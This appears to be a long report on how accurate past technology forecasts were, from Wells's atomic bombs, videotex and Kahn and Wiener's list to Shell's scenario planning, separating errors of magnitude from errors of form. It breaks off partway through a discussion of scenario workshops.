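H. G. Wells published *The World Set Free* in 1914, three decades before anyone built a nuclear weapon. In the novel, a scientist learns to release atomic energy in 1933, and in 1956 the great powers begin dropping "atomic bombs" on each other's capitals. The narrator says that by then a man could carry in a handbag enough energy to "wreck half a city". Wells took much of the physics from a book on radium by the chemist Frederick Soddy.

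Scoring H. G. Wells's *The World Set Free* as a forecast is a little generous, because a novelist doesn't promise that the events of a story will happen. Its clearest technical claim is about what one bomb can do. Wells got that magnitude right: in August 1945 a single American bomb destroyed most of Hiroshima, and about 140,000 people had died by the end of the year. He did much worse if the war is scored instead, because in the novel the bombs set about two hundred places on fire and the survivors establish a world government.

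The date holds up well. Wells was looking 42 years ahead, so Mullins's 30 per cent allowance gives a window of about twelve and a half years on either side of 1956, and 1945 falls just inside it.

On form, Wells was right that the energy would come from atoms and that aircraft would deliver the bombs, but wrong about most of the rest. His bombs contain an invented element, Carolinum, and go on exploding, losing half their strength every seventeen days. An airman lifts one by its handles and drops it over the side of the plane, whereas the Hiroshima bomb weighed more than four tonnes. It released its energy in a tiny fraction of a second through a chain reaction in uranium, which Wells did not foresee.

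Despite these errors, a diplomat in 1914 who wondered whether science might make war between great powers unbearable would have learned something true and important from the novel. A city engineer who used it to plan for the aftermath would have gone badly wrong, because Wells's craters burn for years and nobody can go near them, whereas in Hiroshima trams were running again on one stretch of line three days after the bomb. For the engineer this is an error of form, and the weapon's details differ enough from the real bomb's that this report classifies it that way too.

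### Videotex and the picturephone

In the 1970s and 1980s, telephone companies and newspaper publishers expected to bring information services into the home through videotex. Customers would call up pages of text and simple graphics from a central computer, over a telephone line or cable, and read them on a television or special terminal. The Institute for the Future, a Californian research group, studied the technology for the US National Science Foundation. It forecast that 40 per cent of American households would have two-way videotex by the end of the century, *The New York Times* reported in June 1982.

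Videotex itself did poorly almost everywhere. The British Post Office opened its Prestel service in 1979 and never attracted more than about 90,000 subscribers. The newspaper group Knight-Ridder launched Viewtron in Florida in 1983 and closed it in 1986, after losing about $50 million. Yet the US Department of Commerce reported that 41.5 per cent of American households had internet access in August 2000. They used it for much of what the institute had expected people to do with videotex, including sending messages, reading news, shopping and banking.

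This is a very clear case of a forecast that was wrong about form. The institute predicted what percentage of households would have a two-way information service by a given date, and the actual share came within two percentage points. But the device was a personal computer, and the information came from millions of separate websites instead of one company's central computer. The precision was partly luck, since the share was rising fast and had been only 26.2 per cent in December 1998. Still, a forecast made eighteen years ahead would have been impressive even if it had been off by two or three years.

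A strict scorer could object that the institute forecast videotex and that hardly anyone had it. The objection is stronger here than it would be for a forecast that named only the service. It would have mattered a great deal to Knight-Ridder, which spent its money on the device. In France, though, the state telephone company gave away terminals for its own videotex system, Minitel, and at the peak there were about nine million of them. A forecaster who wrote the same sentence about France would have had a good case for a full hit on form.

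The American telephone company AT&T made a similar error with video calls, but was much further off on the date. It showed its Picturephone at the New York World's Fair in 1964 and began selling a commercial service in Pittsburgh in 1970, at $160 a month. It expected a million sets to be in use by 1980, but the service never had as many as 500 subscribers. Far more than a million people now make video calls, on phones and computers and usually over the internet, through companies that did not exist in 1970. AT&T was right that video calling would spread widely and wrong about how. Its forecast still counts as a miss once the date is included, and the date matters to a company that has to pay for the equipment in the meantime.

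### Supersonic airliners

The US Federal Aviation Agency, which was planning an American supersonic airliner in the 1960s, estimated a market for 500 such aircraft by 1990. Boeing expected supersonic aircraft to take over passenger travel, so it put the 747's cockpit above the main deck to let airlines load freight through the nose.

Boeing gave up its supersonic design after Congress stopped the funding in 1971, but Britain and France built Concorde, which flew at twice the speed of sound and crossed the Atlantic in about three and a half hours. British Airways and Air France operated 14 of them between 1976 and 2003. The Soviet Union's Tupolev Tu-144 carried passengers for only a few months. The agency was right about the kind of aircraft and roughly when it would appear, but it overestimated the number in service by a factor of about 35.

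*What we got wrong*, from the European Union Institute for Security Studies (EUISS), uses Concorde to argue that forecasters find it easier to predict a device than how people will respond to it. The plane was technically impressive but didn't make enough money. It burned a lot of fuel to carry about 100 people, and its sonic boom led the United States to ban civil supersonic flight over land in 1973. An engineer in 1963 could have known all the relevant aerodynamics without knowing what passengers would pay to save three hours, or how much noise the people below would tolerate.

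The verdict here also depends on which outcome is scored. The agency forecast demand for supersonic aircraft, so its error was one of magnitude. Had it forecast that millions of ordinary people would cross oceans by air, and that they would do so in supersonic jets, its error would have been one of form. People did cross in large numbers, many of them on the subsonic 747, of which Boeing built more than 1,500.

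### Cheap communication, "perhaps" by satellite

In *The Year 2000* (1967), Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, listed a hundred technical innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. One was inexpensive, high-capacity communication for homes and businesses at every distance from local to worldwide, "perhaps using satellites, lasers, and light pipes". Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, reports that eight experts later rated the whole list for a study by Richard Albright. The communication forecast was among the four they rated highest.

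The forecast contains no figure, so the scorer has to supply a threshold for "inexpensive" and "high-capacity". Prices met almost any reasonable threshold. In 1990 dollars, a three-minute call from New York to London cost about $32 in 1970 and about $3 in 1990, and the price fell further over the next decade. Capacity is less certain. Cables between continents could carry enormous amounts of data by 2000, but only about one in ten American households with internet access had broadband. The part of the forecast about homes came true a few years late, so the experts' high rating seems slightly generous.

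Kahn and Wiener were confident about the outcome but wrote "perhaps" about the means, which makes the form of their forecast difficult to score. Muehlhauser infers from their description of a second, "less likely" list that they gave each of the hundred innovations a chance of more than 83 per cent.

The tentative part proved correct. By 2000, most traffic between continents travelled as laser light through glass fibres, which are light pipes. Engineers had only recently begun to take such fibres seriously for long distances, after a 1966 paper by Charles Kao and George Hockham, so this was more than a safe guess. Even so, Kahn and Wiener deserve less credit than if they had left out "perhaps", because nobody could have called the forecast wrong if some other method had carried the traffic. Under Mullins's rule on hedged wording, a scorer would probably leave out the form and score only the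 rest.

Hedging like this is honest, but it didn't help investors choose between satellites and fibre. The satellite telephone company Iridium spent about $5 billion, opened its service in November 1998 and filed for bankruptcy nine months later.

### The five in one table

With the date set aside, the five forecasts fall into the four cells as follows.

| | Form right | Form wrong |
|---|---|---|
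| **Magnitude right** | Kahn and Wiener's cheap communication, with the form hedged | Wells's atomic bombs, judged by the damage one bomb does; videotex and the picturephone |
| **Magnitude wrong** | Supersonic airliners | Flying cars |

Two of the five are form errors, but that 40 per cent is not a reliable estimate of how often forecasters make them, because people remember these forecasts for how they turned out. The flying car is a good joke, Wells's bombs are uncanny, and Concorde was beautiful and lost money. People don't retell correct forecasts of a modest rise in refrigerator sales. Anyone who looks through a century of famous forecasts will find examples of each kind of error, whatever the true proportions.

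Famous cases also tend to be extreme, while most predictions, as EUISS points out, are neither entirely right nor entirely wrong. Estimating how often each kind of error occurs requires a set of forecasts chosen without regard to how they turned out.

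## How often forecasters got the magnitude right and the form wrong

Since the 1970s, researchers have several times scored large sets of old forecasts that weren't chosen for being memorable. In most of these sets, between a third and a half of the forecasts came true. But none of the researchers scored magnitude and form separately, so the rate of form errors has to be estimated indirectly. A sample of twenty forecasts, scored below, suggests a rate of about one in ten, but with so few forecasts the true rate could easily be 3 per cent or 30 per cent.

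### How many came true at all

*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared predictions that Americans made in those years with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were in the process of doing so. This was a generous test, since a prediction from 1895 could count as correct even if the change was still unfinished in the 1970s. General technical expertise improved accuracy slightly at best, and expertise in the particular field didn't improve it at all. Predictions that things would stay the same were right about as often as predictions of change.

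The best-studied set of forecasts is Kahn and Wiener's list of a hundred innovations. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked eight experts to grade each item on a five-step scale of "Bingo", "Okay", "Not Yet", "Oops" and "What?". About 45 per cent of the items averaged "Okay" or better, which counted as accurate. About 80 per cent of those on computers and communication met that standard, but no more than half did in each of the other eight fields, which included health, defence and aerospace. Albright attributes the difference to the steady trends that the capability and cost of computing followed for decades. The worst-rated items included human hibernation, the use of nuclear explosives for mining, and cheap missile defence.

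Kahn and Wiener had expected to do much better. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates behind the list. Muehlhauser takes this to mean that they expected that share of the items to come true, which would make them hugely overconfident. He also considers a more charitable reading, that they gave most items a 65 to 90 per cent chance, but they would still be overconfident.

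Mullins covered a wider range of subjects, with forecasts from 16 documents about population, the economy, energy and the environment as well as technology. Of the 435 forecasts that the team could check, 152 (35 per cent) came true within the permitted window around their date. Accuracy varied widely between documents. NASA's *Outlook for Space* was right on 19 of 28 forecasts, and RAND's 1964 panel was right on 11 of 61.

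Arb Research's study of three science fiction writers gives a similar figure. In the tables Karnofsky published from it, 171 of 458 predictions were correct, or 37 per cent. The share is 44 per cent without the unclear cases.

| Retrospective | Forecasts | What counted as a hit | Share of hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wise | American predictions, 1890–1940 | Came true, or on the way | Under half |
| Albright | 100 innovations expected by 2000 | Average grade of "Okay" or better | About 45% |
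| Mullins | 435 long-range forecasts | Happened close to the predicted date | 35% |
| Arb, in Karnofsky | 458 predictions by three writers | Scored "correct" | 37% or 44% |

These percentages are less consistent than they look, because different scorers can get very different results from the same forecasts. Rantanen (2007) counted only about 20 of Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations as having happened by 2000. Hines, who teaches forecasting at the University of Houston, was surprised by Albright's low figure and went through the list again, trying to grade strictly. He found that 49 per cent had clearly occurred and another 25 per cent were close, which makes 74 per cent if the close ones count.

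Counting partly right forecasts as successes can produce high success rates. The Wilson Quarterly's *A Solid B+ for Prediction* reports that about 80 per cent of the predictions in H. G. Wells's *Anticipations* (1901) were at least partly right. A forecast with the right magnitude and the wrong form is partly right by definition, so a study that scores this way will count it as a success. Kott and Perconti also gave partial credit in their study of army technology.

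### Right event, wrong year

The retrospectives measure errors of date. An American firm, the Tauri Group, later called Bryce, where Mullins worked, produced the largest retrospectives. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) describes two studies that the firm did for the US Defense Department. In the first, analysts verified 310 forecasts. In the second, they extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and verified 1,055. The rest were too vague, or nobody could establish what had happened, so these studies mostly describe forecasters who wrote clearly.

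In the first study, *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) tested nine attributes of a forecast, such as its subject and the kind of publication it appeared in. Only the method and how far ahead the forecaster was looking made a statistically significant difference to accuracy. Quantitative methods did best overall, mainly because they were better at predicting dates. Experts had the best record of predicting events that eventually happened.

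The 2018 study by Mullins doesn't support the first half of that conclusion. Its statistical tests excluded a dozen extreme cases, leaving 423. Regardless of date, 19 of the 58 expert forecasts came true, compared with 52 of the 78 that used quantitative trends. But nearly all of the expert forecasts came from RAND's 1964 panel, so this may only show that one group of experts did badly. The panel also wasn't consistently too optimistic, since the events that happened came about six years earlier than it had expected, on average.

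The two studies also differ on whether longer-range forecasts are less accurate. Fye and colleagues found that forecasts got worse as they looked further ahead. In Mullins's set, forecasts of ten years, eleven to twenty years, and more than twenty years all succeeded about a third of the time. The difference is smaller than it seems, because Mullins included no short forecasts and allowed longer ones a wider window.

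By Mullins's figures, 236 of the 423 forecasts came true at some point, 152 of them inside the window. The other 84, about a fifth of all the forecasts, were wrong only about the date, as the event happened before or after the window. The remaining 187, or 44 per cent, did not come true at all.

Nobody can do the same calculation for form. Suppose Mullins's team had assessed the Milltown consultant, who expected half of households to order groceries on cable terminals. An analyst would put the forecast among the 236 if they concentrated on the groceries, or among the 187 if they concentrated on the terminals. The published totals don't show how many forecasts of this kind there were, or how the analysts classified them.

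### Magnitude without form

Forecasts that give a magnitude but almost no detail about form offer a rough test. If forecasters are generally good at predicting the size of a change and bad only at predicting its form, these forecasts should do well.

Forecasters in the 1970s got the magnitude of future US energy use wrong. In *What Can History Teach Us?*, Craig, Gadgil and Koomey (2002) reviewed dozens of forecasts for the year 2000 that the US Department of Energy had collected. Actual use was 105 exajoules, at the very bottom of the forecast range and lower than almost every forecaster had thought plausible. The forecasters had overestimated energy use and been too sure of their estimates.

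The energy forecasts were too high mainly because forecasters expected the economy to keep using energy as it had before. After the oil embargo of 1973 and the second price shock in 1979, Americans found ways to produce more with less fuel. The US Atomic Energy Commission had made a similar mistake about electricity in 1962, when it projected past growth forward and used the result to argue for nuclear power stations. Growth in electricity use fell to a few per cent a year after the shocks, and by the 1980s new orders for nuclear plants had stopped. In both cases, forecasters got the magnitude wrong because they misjudged how people would respond.

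Energy forecasts are an unusually harsh test because people who hear that fuel will run short may start to save it. Craig and colleagues point out that a forecast can turn out wrong because people acted on it, and policymakers confirmed in interviews that some of these forecasts influenced policy. It is hard to know how much of the gap between forecast and outcome this explains.

Craig and colleagues identify one forecaster who came close to the actual total, the energy analyst Amory Lovins, whose 1970s scenario had much lower energy use than the others. But Lovins also expected small-scale renewable sources, such as solar heating, to supply about a third of the country's energy by 2000. All renewables together supplied about 6 per cent, mostly from hydroelectric dams and burning wood. So the best-known success in this set was also wrong about form. Relying on his total would have kept a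 utility from building power stations it didn't need, but a solar panel manufacturer that relied on his renewables forecast might have gone bankrupt.

Mullins's breakdown by subject gives no sign that magnitude is easy to forecast either. Forecasts about the economy, most of which are numbers such as growth rates, succeeded only 18 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for population and 37 per cent for technology. Population is easier to forecast because most of the people who will be alive in twenty years have already been born. These rates are only loosely comparable, since it is harder to predict a figure for national income correctly than to predict correctly that some machine will exist.

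Two other results also fit poorly with the popular idea that forecasters foresee a big change but get the machine wrong. Wise found that predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. Karnofsky's tables show the same pattern for all three science fiction writers. Excluding unclear cases, they were right in 110 of 216 predictions (51 per cent) about what technology would be able to do, but only 61 of 173 (35 per cent) about how it would interact with the economy or culture. An effect is not quite the same as a magnitude, because a prediction about something like family life may not involve a size at all. Still, magnitude usually has to do with what people end up doing, which forecasters seem to find harder to predict than the machines.

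In a 2016 study of when advanced AI might arrive, however, Muehlhauser suggested that it is probably easier to forecast what machines will be able to do than how they will do it. For example, it should be easier to predict how much computation a dollar will buy in twenty years than which kind of chip will provide it. Buyers want the capability and will pay for whichever technology delivers it. None of the retrospectives tested this directly. Albright's result for computing is consistent with it, but the energy case shows that a long, steady trend can break when people have a reason to change their behaviour.

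### "Fine" or 7 per cent

People who look at these records disagree about whether they are any good. The clearest disagreement is between Karnofsky, who commissioned Arb's study, and the software engineer Dan Luu.

Karnofsky wanted forecasters who had not become famous for being right. He chose Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein because people call them the "Big Three" of science fiction. Arb collected about a third of their non-fiction and scored the predictions made at least thirty years ahead.

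| | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous or near miss | Correct, as a share of clear verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% |
| All three | 171 | 218 | 69 | 44% |

Karnofsky called this record "fine". The predictions themselves, particularly Asimov's, impressed him more than the percentage. In 1964 Asimov wrote that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would use the screen of a telephone to study documents and read books. Of the predictions that Arb rated difficult, 10 of Asimov's 21 came true, compared with 1 of Heinlein's 17. Several of Heinlein's correct predictions were safe ones, such as that nobody would have invented time travel. Karnofsky added that these were casual remarks by novelists, and that people who spend years studying the future of AI ought to do at least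 as well.

Luu started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and found that most of them did badly. Ray Kurzweil is often said to have a success rate of 86 per cent, based on 115 of 147 predictions being correct and another 12 being "essentially correct" because they were only a year or two out. Luu checked a list of Kurzweil's predictions that a popular article had cited to support that figure, and scored it at 7 per cent. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3 per cent and the futurist Patrick Dixon 10 per cent.

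Other people have scored the accuracy of Kurzweil's predictions at between 7 and 86 per cent. Karnofsky cites two projects that assessed predictions from a book Kurzweil published in 1999. The predictions for 2009 were true about as often as they were false. Of those for 2019, 52 per cent were plainly false, and the false and mostly false ones together outnumbered the true ones by almost three to one.

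Luu's main complaint about Kurzweil is that he rounds up, both when he makes predictions and when he judges them. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that medicine was adding almost half a year to life expectancy every year, and that within ten years it would be adding more than a year. By Luu's account the actual annual gain was about 0.3 years worldwide and 0.2 in the United States, so Kurzweil got the magnitude wrong. Luu thinks most of Kurzweil's misses come from a belief that growth would keep accelerating in almost every field. At least in the predictions Luu reviewed, Kurzweil erred more on the big picture than on the details.

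Karnofsky and Luu disagree partly because they scored different people and had different aims. Karnofsky was answering readers who thought it pointless to look decades ahead, and for that purpose it is enough that a thoughtful amateur can be right about 40 per cent of the time on questions that weren't obvious. Luu wanted to know whose methods to trust, and found that people with deep knowledge of a subject did much better than people who applied one big idea to everything. Karnofsky's verdict of "fine" seems right for his question, but it depends heavily on how difficult the predictions were. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, was more pessimistic after looking for records of long-range forecasts himself. He mainly found that it is difficult to learn much of value from them, partly because so many forecasts are too imprecise to judge.

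### Where the form errors are

Arb's middle category holds 69 of the 458 predictions, or 15 per cent. The true rate of form errors could be higher or lower than this, even though a form error is a kind of near miss and might seem to belong in that category.

The 69 predictions in the middle category don't give a minimum number of form errors, because a prediction can land there for other reasons. The wording may be unclear, the evidence may be missing, or the event may have nearly happened. In principle, all 69 could be cases like these, with no form errors among them.

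It is not a maximum either, because scorers may have put form errors in the other two classes. Clarke predicted in 1964 that communications satellites would let people contact their friends anywhere on Earth without knowing where they were. Arb scored this as correct, and people can do it. But a call from London to Bali normally travels through mobile phone masts and undersea cables, and satellites play little part, so the prediction is a form error by the definition used here. A strict scorer, conversely, would mark the Milltown consultant's forecast incorrect because nobody bought the terminals.

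No published retrospective seems to have scored magnitude and form separately for a whole set of forecasts. Albright's experts could choose "Not Yet" for an innovation that was late, but had no grade for one that arrived by another route. Mullins recorded whether an event happened, when it happened and how much interpretation the forecast's wording needed. Fye and colleagues coded nine attributes, but not whether the predicted means matched the actual means.

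### Twenty items from Kahn and Wiener's list

Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations are a convenient test set. The table below takes every fifth item, from number 5 to number 100, to avoid favoring the memorable ones. The scores are illustrative and were made for this report, not taken from a published study.

An item got the magnitude right if, by the end of 2000, the people or firms it was meant for commonly had what it described, to the extent it claimed. It got the form right if the change came about through the device or method it named. Many items named no device or method. If the change did not happen, there is no form to score.

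| No. | What Kahn and Wiener expected | Magnitude | Form | The position in 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | New aircraft, such as hovercraft, vertical take-off and giant or supersonic jets | Right | Right | Jumbo jets were standard on long routes |
| 10 | New power for land transport, such as batteries, fuel cells or turbines | Wrong | – | Nearly all cars burned petrol or diesel |
| 15 | New techniques for protecting the environment | Right | None named | Catalytic converters were common |
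| 20 | Cheap one-off goods, designed by computer and made automatically | Wrong | – | One-off goods still cost far more than mass-produced ones |
| 25 | More mechanised housework | Right | None named | Microwave ovens and dishwashers had spread |
| 30 | New techniques of surveillance | Right | None named | Security cameras were common |
| 35 | Human hibernation for months or years | Wrong | – | Nobody had done it |
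| 40 | Ability to choose the sex of unborn children | Right | None named | Parents could use embryo tests, or scans and abortion |
| 45 | Synthetic food and drink that could compete with the ordinary kind | Wrong | – | Sweeteners sold well, but little else did |
| 50 | More transplants of human organs | Right | Right | American surgeons did over 20,000 a year |
| 55 | Extensive use of robots and machines "slaved" to humans | Right | Right | Factories had hundreds of thousands of robots |
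| 60 | Better building materials and equipment, such as glass of variable tint and thermoelectric heating | Right | Wrong | Coated insulating glass and plastic window frames spread instead |
| 65 | Much better construction machinery | Right | None named | Hydraulic diggers had replaced cable-operated ones |
| 70 | Simple, cheap home video recording | Right | None named | Most American homes had a video recorder |
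| 75 | Shared, interconnected computers, available to homes and businesses and charged by use | Right | Wrong | People went online with computers of their own |
| 80 | Very cheap buildings | Wrong | – | New American houses cost more than in 1967, after inflation |
| 85 | Durable electronics that needed no maintenance | Right | None named | Transistors had replaced valves that burned out |
| 90 | Television conferences | Right | Right | Large companies held them routinely |
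| 95 | New methods of teaching languages quickly | Wrong | – | Learning a language still took years |
| 100 | Extensive use of biological processes to extract minerals | Right | Right | Large mines used bacteria to extract copper and gold |

Fourteen of the 20 items got the magnitude right. Seven of those 14 also named a device or method, and two of the seven, numbers 60 and 75, got it wrong. So 10 per cent of the 20 items were right about magnitude and wrong about form. If the 20 behave like a random sample, the 95 per cent confidence interval, which is roughly the range of true rates that fit the result, is 3 to 30 per cent. Among those seven items, the rate is 29 per cent, with an interval of 8 to 64 per cent.

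The forecast of shared computers is the more instructive of the two errors. In 1967 computers were far too expensive for households, and companies were already selling time on large machines to customers who connected by telephone. Kahn and Wiener expected this arrangement to become much more common. They correctly predicted that homes and businesses would use interconnected computers, but wrongly expected people to rent time on somebody else's machine. An electricity company relying on this forecast would have been right to expect more demand, but a company that invested in central computers to rent out to households would have lost money.

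These scores depend on judgement as well as on luck in the sample. Fourteen out of 20 is 70 per cent, far above the 45 per cent that Albright's experts allowed and close to the figure that Hines gets by adding "close" items to clear ones. Some items were almost certain to come true, such as the forecast that someone would find a new technique for protecting the environment within 33 years. Item 60 is almost as vague, and a strict scorer might exclude it, which would leave one form error. But a scorer who thinks item 55 was mainly about machines that copy a person's movements would mark its form wrong, because most factory robots followed a program, and that would bring the form errors to three. Hindsight bias may also have affected every row, because anyone who scores the list today knows how things turned out.

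Half of the items that came true on Kahn and Wiener's list of innovations named no means, so they couldn't be wrong about form. A list of more specific forecasts might well contain more form errors, and it would probably contain more plain misses too. In this sample, six innovations didn't arrive on the scale that Kahn and Wiener expected, and two arrived by another route. Someone reading an old forecast of a great change therefore has more reason to doubt that the change will come at all than to doubt the form it will take.

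### Changes that were missing from the forecasts

None of these rates covers the large changes that forecasters never mentioned.

*Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* (Funk, 2017) is a rare attempt to count how technology forecasts turned out. Each year MIT's magazine *Technology Review* lists ten technologies that it expects to profoundly affect the economy and how people live. Funk looked up the sales, as of about 2015, of the technologies on the 2001, 2003, 2004 and 2005 lists. Seven of the forty were too broad to measure. Only four had sales of more than $10 billion: data mining, biometrics, distributed storage and power grid control. Fourteen had sales below $100 million.

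Funk then searched the business press and found eight technologies that had taken off since 2003, passed $10 billion in sales and never appeared on the magazine's lists. Smartphones were the largest, with sales of $400 billion, followed by cloud computing at $175 billion, the internet of things at $130 billion and tablet computers at $60 billion. The others were social networking, financial technology, electronic books and wearable devices. The magazine's closest entry to the smartphone by 2005 was viruses that infect mobile phones.

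Across the two groups, the magazine had named four of twelve large technologies. The true share may be lower, since Funk did not try to find every technology it missed. Funk's measure, sales, is only a rough guide to how much a technology changes people's lives, and the categories overlap, because many people use social networks on a smartphone. Funk blames the misses on the magazine's reliance on university researchers, who tend to expect new products to come out of new science. Several of the products it missed combined parts that already existed.

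Some earlier forecasts had described features of the smartphone. Number 81 on Kahn and Wiener's list, which the sample above skips, was a personal pager, or perhaps even a two-way pocket telephone. Asimov had described reading documents on a telephone screen three years earlier. But a company that relied on *Technology Review* in 2005, two years before the iPhone went on sale, would have had no forecast of the smartphone to prepare for.

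## What scenario planning improves and what it does not

Scenario planning has been popular with large organisations for decades. *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) reports that by 1981, 38 per cent of the thousand largest American companies said they used it. There is little evidence that scenarios match events better than other forecasts do, and only modest evidence that people who use them make better decisions, though the method seems well suited to changes whose form nobody can foresee.

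### How Shell's planners worked

The oil company Royal Dutch Shell made scenarios famous in business. From 1971 to 1981, the economist Pierre Wack ran the department there that studied the business environment. In *Scenarios*, Wack (1985) describes how the method developed, and his account can be summarized in five steps.

Planners start with a decision. An oil company, for example, has to decide years ahead whether to build refineries and tankers. Shell's 1971 scenarios described four futures: business as usual, a tripling of the tax that oil-producing countries collected, slow economic growth, and a shift towards coal and nuclear power. The numbers were reasonable, but the scenarios had no clear link to decisions like these, so top managers couldn't see what they should do differently.

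The planners then separate what is already settled from what is still open. In Wack's example, heavy monsoon rain on the upper Ganges means a flood will reach Rishikesh within two days and Benares about a week after the rain. Shell looked for similar facts about oil. Iran would soon be pumping oil faster than companies were finding it there, so it would gain more by raising prices than by raising output. The oil companies' plans required Saudi Arabia to produce 20 million barrels a day by 1985, but its government had no good use for that much revenue. The industrial countries' demand for imported oil was growing quickly. By 1973 the planners regarded a steep price rise as settled, but its date, its size and the reactions of governments were still open.

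The third step is to write a few contrasting scenarios. In September 1972 Shell's planners presented six, in two families. In the first family, a supply disruption came in 1975, when the producers were due to renegotiate a price agreement, and the three versions differed in whether markets, governments or nobody solved the problem. In the second family, there was enough oil. The planners didn't believe this would happen, but they wanted managers to see how much luck the company's existing plans required. Wack later thought six was far too many.

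Next, the planners test existing plans against each scenario. Shell asked its largest operating companies to check their strategies against two of the disruption scenarios and one of the optimistic ones. In 1973 it added two "phantom" scenarios, in which the disruption came 5 or 15 years late, to work out how much it would regret preparing too soon.

Finally, they watch for early signs. *Scenario planning*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that people who have chosen good indicators can tell which scenario they are in while there is still time to act. One such sign for Shell came when the Saudi oil minister, Sheikh Yamani, remarked that leaving oil in the ground would be more profitable than selling it and banking the money.

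Most practitioners now use a quicker version, according to the European Environment Agency's *Looking back on looking forward* (2009). They pick the two uncertainties they consider most important and cross them to get four scenarios. Wack had tried much the same thing in France in 1970, using natural gas supply and French oil regulation as the two uncertainties. He found that it gave managers only obvious and conflicting advice.

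### What Shell foresaw about 1973

In October 1973, during a war between Israel and its neighbours, Arab oil producers cut their output and stopped selling to the United States and some other countries. By January 1974 the price of oil had roughly quadrupled.

Shell's planners got the form largely right. They had expected producing countries to hold back oil for political reasons, without any physical shortage, and had told managers to allow for political accidents. The 1972 scenarios put the disruption about two years too late. The planners' accuracy about magnitude is hard to score, because Wack gives no predicted price in his article and admits that in 1973 they did not know "how high the price increase would be". Shell's success is almost the opposite of a form error, because the planners described how the change would come about but left open how large it would be.

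Shell's experience is weak evidence for scenarios as a method. Before Shell adopted them in 1971, its other long-range studies had already predicted that oil would become a sellers' market, and one had predicted major jumps in price. The scenarios helped the planners understand the producers better, but their main purpose became to persuade managers, and at first they persuaded few. Wack estimates that in the months after the 1972 presentations, no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were acting on the scenarios. The 1973 scenarios were more persuasive, though the embargo itself convinced the managers who still had doubts.

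Wack was also assessing his own work, twelve years later. Harvard Business Review (2013) more cautiously credits the planners with foreseeing the decade's oil crises "to some extent". Shell made another good call in 1981 by selling surplus oil before a glut while its competitors were stockpiling. But two good calls don't establish a success rate without a list of the bad ones, and companies have little reason to publicise scenarios that misled them. Derbyshire, Belton and colleagues (2023), in *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science*, call Shell's story "a laurel on which we cannot rest an entire field forever". *Towards a (Pragmatic) Science of Strategic Intervention* describes the literature as full of apparent success stories that are extremely weak as scientific evidence.

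### Do scenarios match events?

The European Environment Agency reviewed 52 pieces of research that evaluated scenarios and found little compelling evidence for their often-claimed benefits. Some of this research looked at whether scenarios include surprises. In 1999 a US commission on national security examined 20 scenario studies and found that all of them tended to extrapolate from current concerns. Another team compared 22 scenario studies and found that eleven, including all those that relied on computer models, contained no sudden break with existing trends. These reviews don't measure accuracy, but planners who leave out surprises will be unprepared for them.

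Mullins offers a more direct comparison, having recorded the method behind each forecast. The table leaves out two small categories.

| Method | Came true close to the predicted date | Share | Documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trends | 38 of 80 | 48% | 3 |
| Qualitative trends | 15 of 37 | 41% | 1 |
| Models | 41 of 109 | 38% | 5 |
| Scenarios and gaming | 40 of 133 | 30% | 4 |
| Expert opinion | 10 of 61 | 16% | 1 |

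Scenarios did worse than quantitative trends and better than expert opinion, but the methods covered different subjects. Forecasters used scenarios for 53 per cent of the predictions about the economy, the subject with the lowest success rate, and quantitative trends for only 10 per cent. If each method had succeeded on the economy at the 18 per cent rate for all economic predictions, scenarios would have been right about 37 per cent of the time on other subjects and quantitative trends about 51 per cent. The economy would then explain only a small part of the gap between the two methods.

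The choice of documents matters more. Of the 133 scenario forecasts, 76 come from one report, the OECD's *Facing the Future* (1979), and only 19 of those came true. NASA's *Outlook for Space* made half of the successful quantitative trend forecasts. Without these two documents, both methods score 37 per cent. This shows that the table compares a handful of reports as much as it compares methods, although dropping one method's largest document and the other's best is not a fair test.

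A success rate is also harsh on scenarios, since at most one of three that exclude one another can come true.

### Do scenarios improve judgment?

People tend to be too sure of their estimates, and scenarios might make them less so. Paul Schoemaker, a management scholar, tested this in experiments published in 1993. MBA students chose strategic issues that interested them, then gave a best guess and a range for related quantities, such as a company's market share. After using scenarios, they gave wider ranges. This is an improvement if the original ranges were too narrow, though a wide enough range will always contain the right answer.

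Derbyshire and colleagues point out that Schoemaker did not assign the students to groups at random, and that some questions had nothing to do with management, such as how many medals would be won at the next Olympics. They ran a similar experiment and did not reproduce the result. Kuhn and Sniezek found the opposite effect in a 1996 experiment. Psychology undergraduates forecast things like world population and Chicago's murder rate over five decades, and those who had used scenarios were more confident than a control group.

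Tetlock tried scenarios on some of the experts in *Expert Political Judgment*. In one exercise, specialists on Canada estimated the chances of various futures, including Quebec's secession, then imagined in detail how each could come about and estimated again. Experts committed to one big idea barely changed their estimates. The more flexible thinkers, who were usually the better forecasters, raised their estimates for so many futures that the probabilities added up to more than 100 per cent, and their accuracy suffered. Planners can at least catch this mistake by adding up the probabilities.

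Phadnis and colleagues ran one-day workshops at three American transport agencies, studying invited experts who had a real decision to make. The experts judged possible investments, such as roads, railways and ports, over the next thirty years. Each gave an opinion before seeing any scenario, after working through one, and again after hearing about the others.

At the first two agencies, most judgments changed between the first questionnaire and the last (55 per cent at one and 69 per cent at the other), but the experts' overall confidence stayed about the same. At the second agency, a US port, average confidence was 0.811 before the workshop and 0.814 after.

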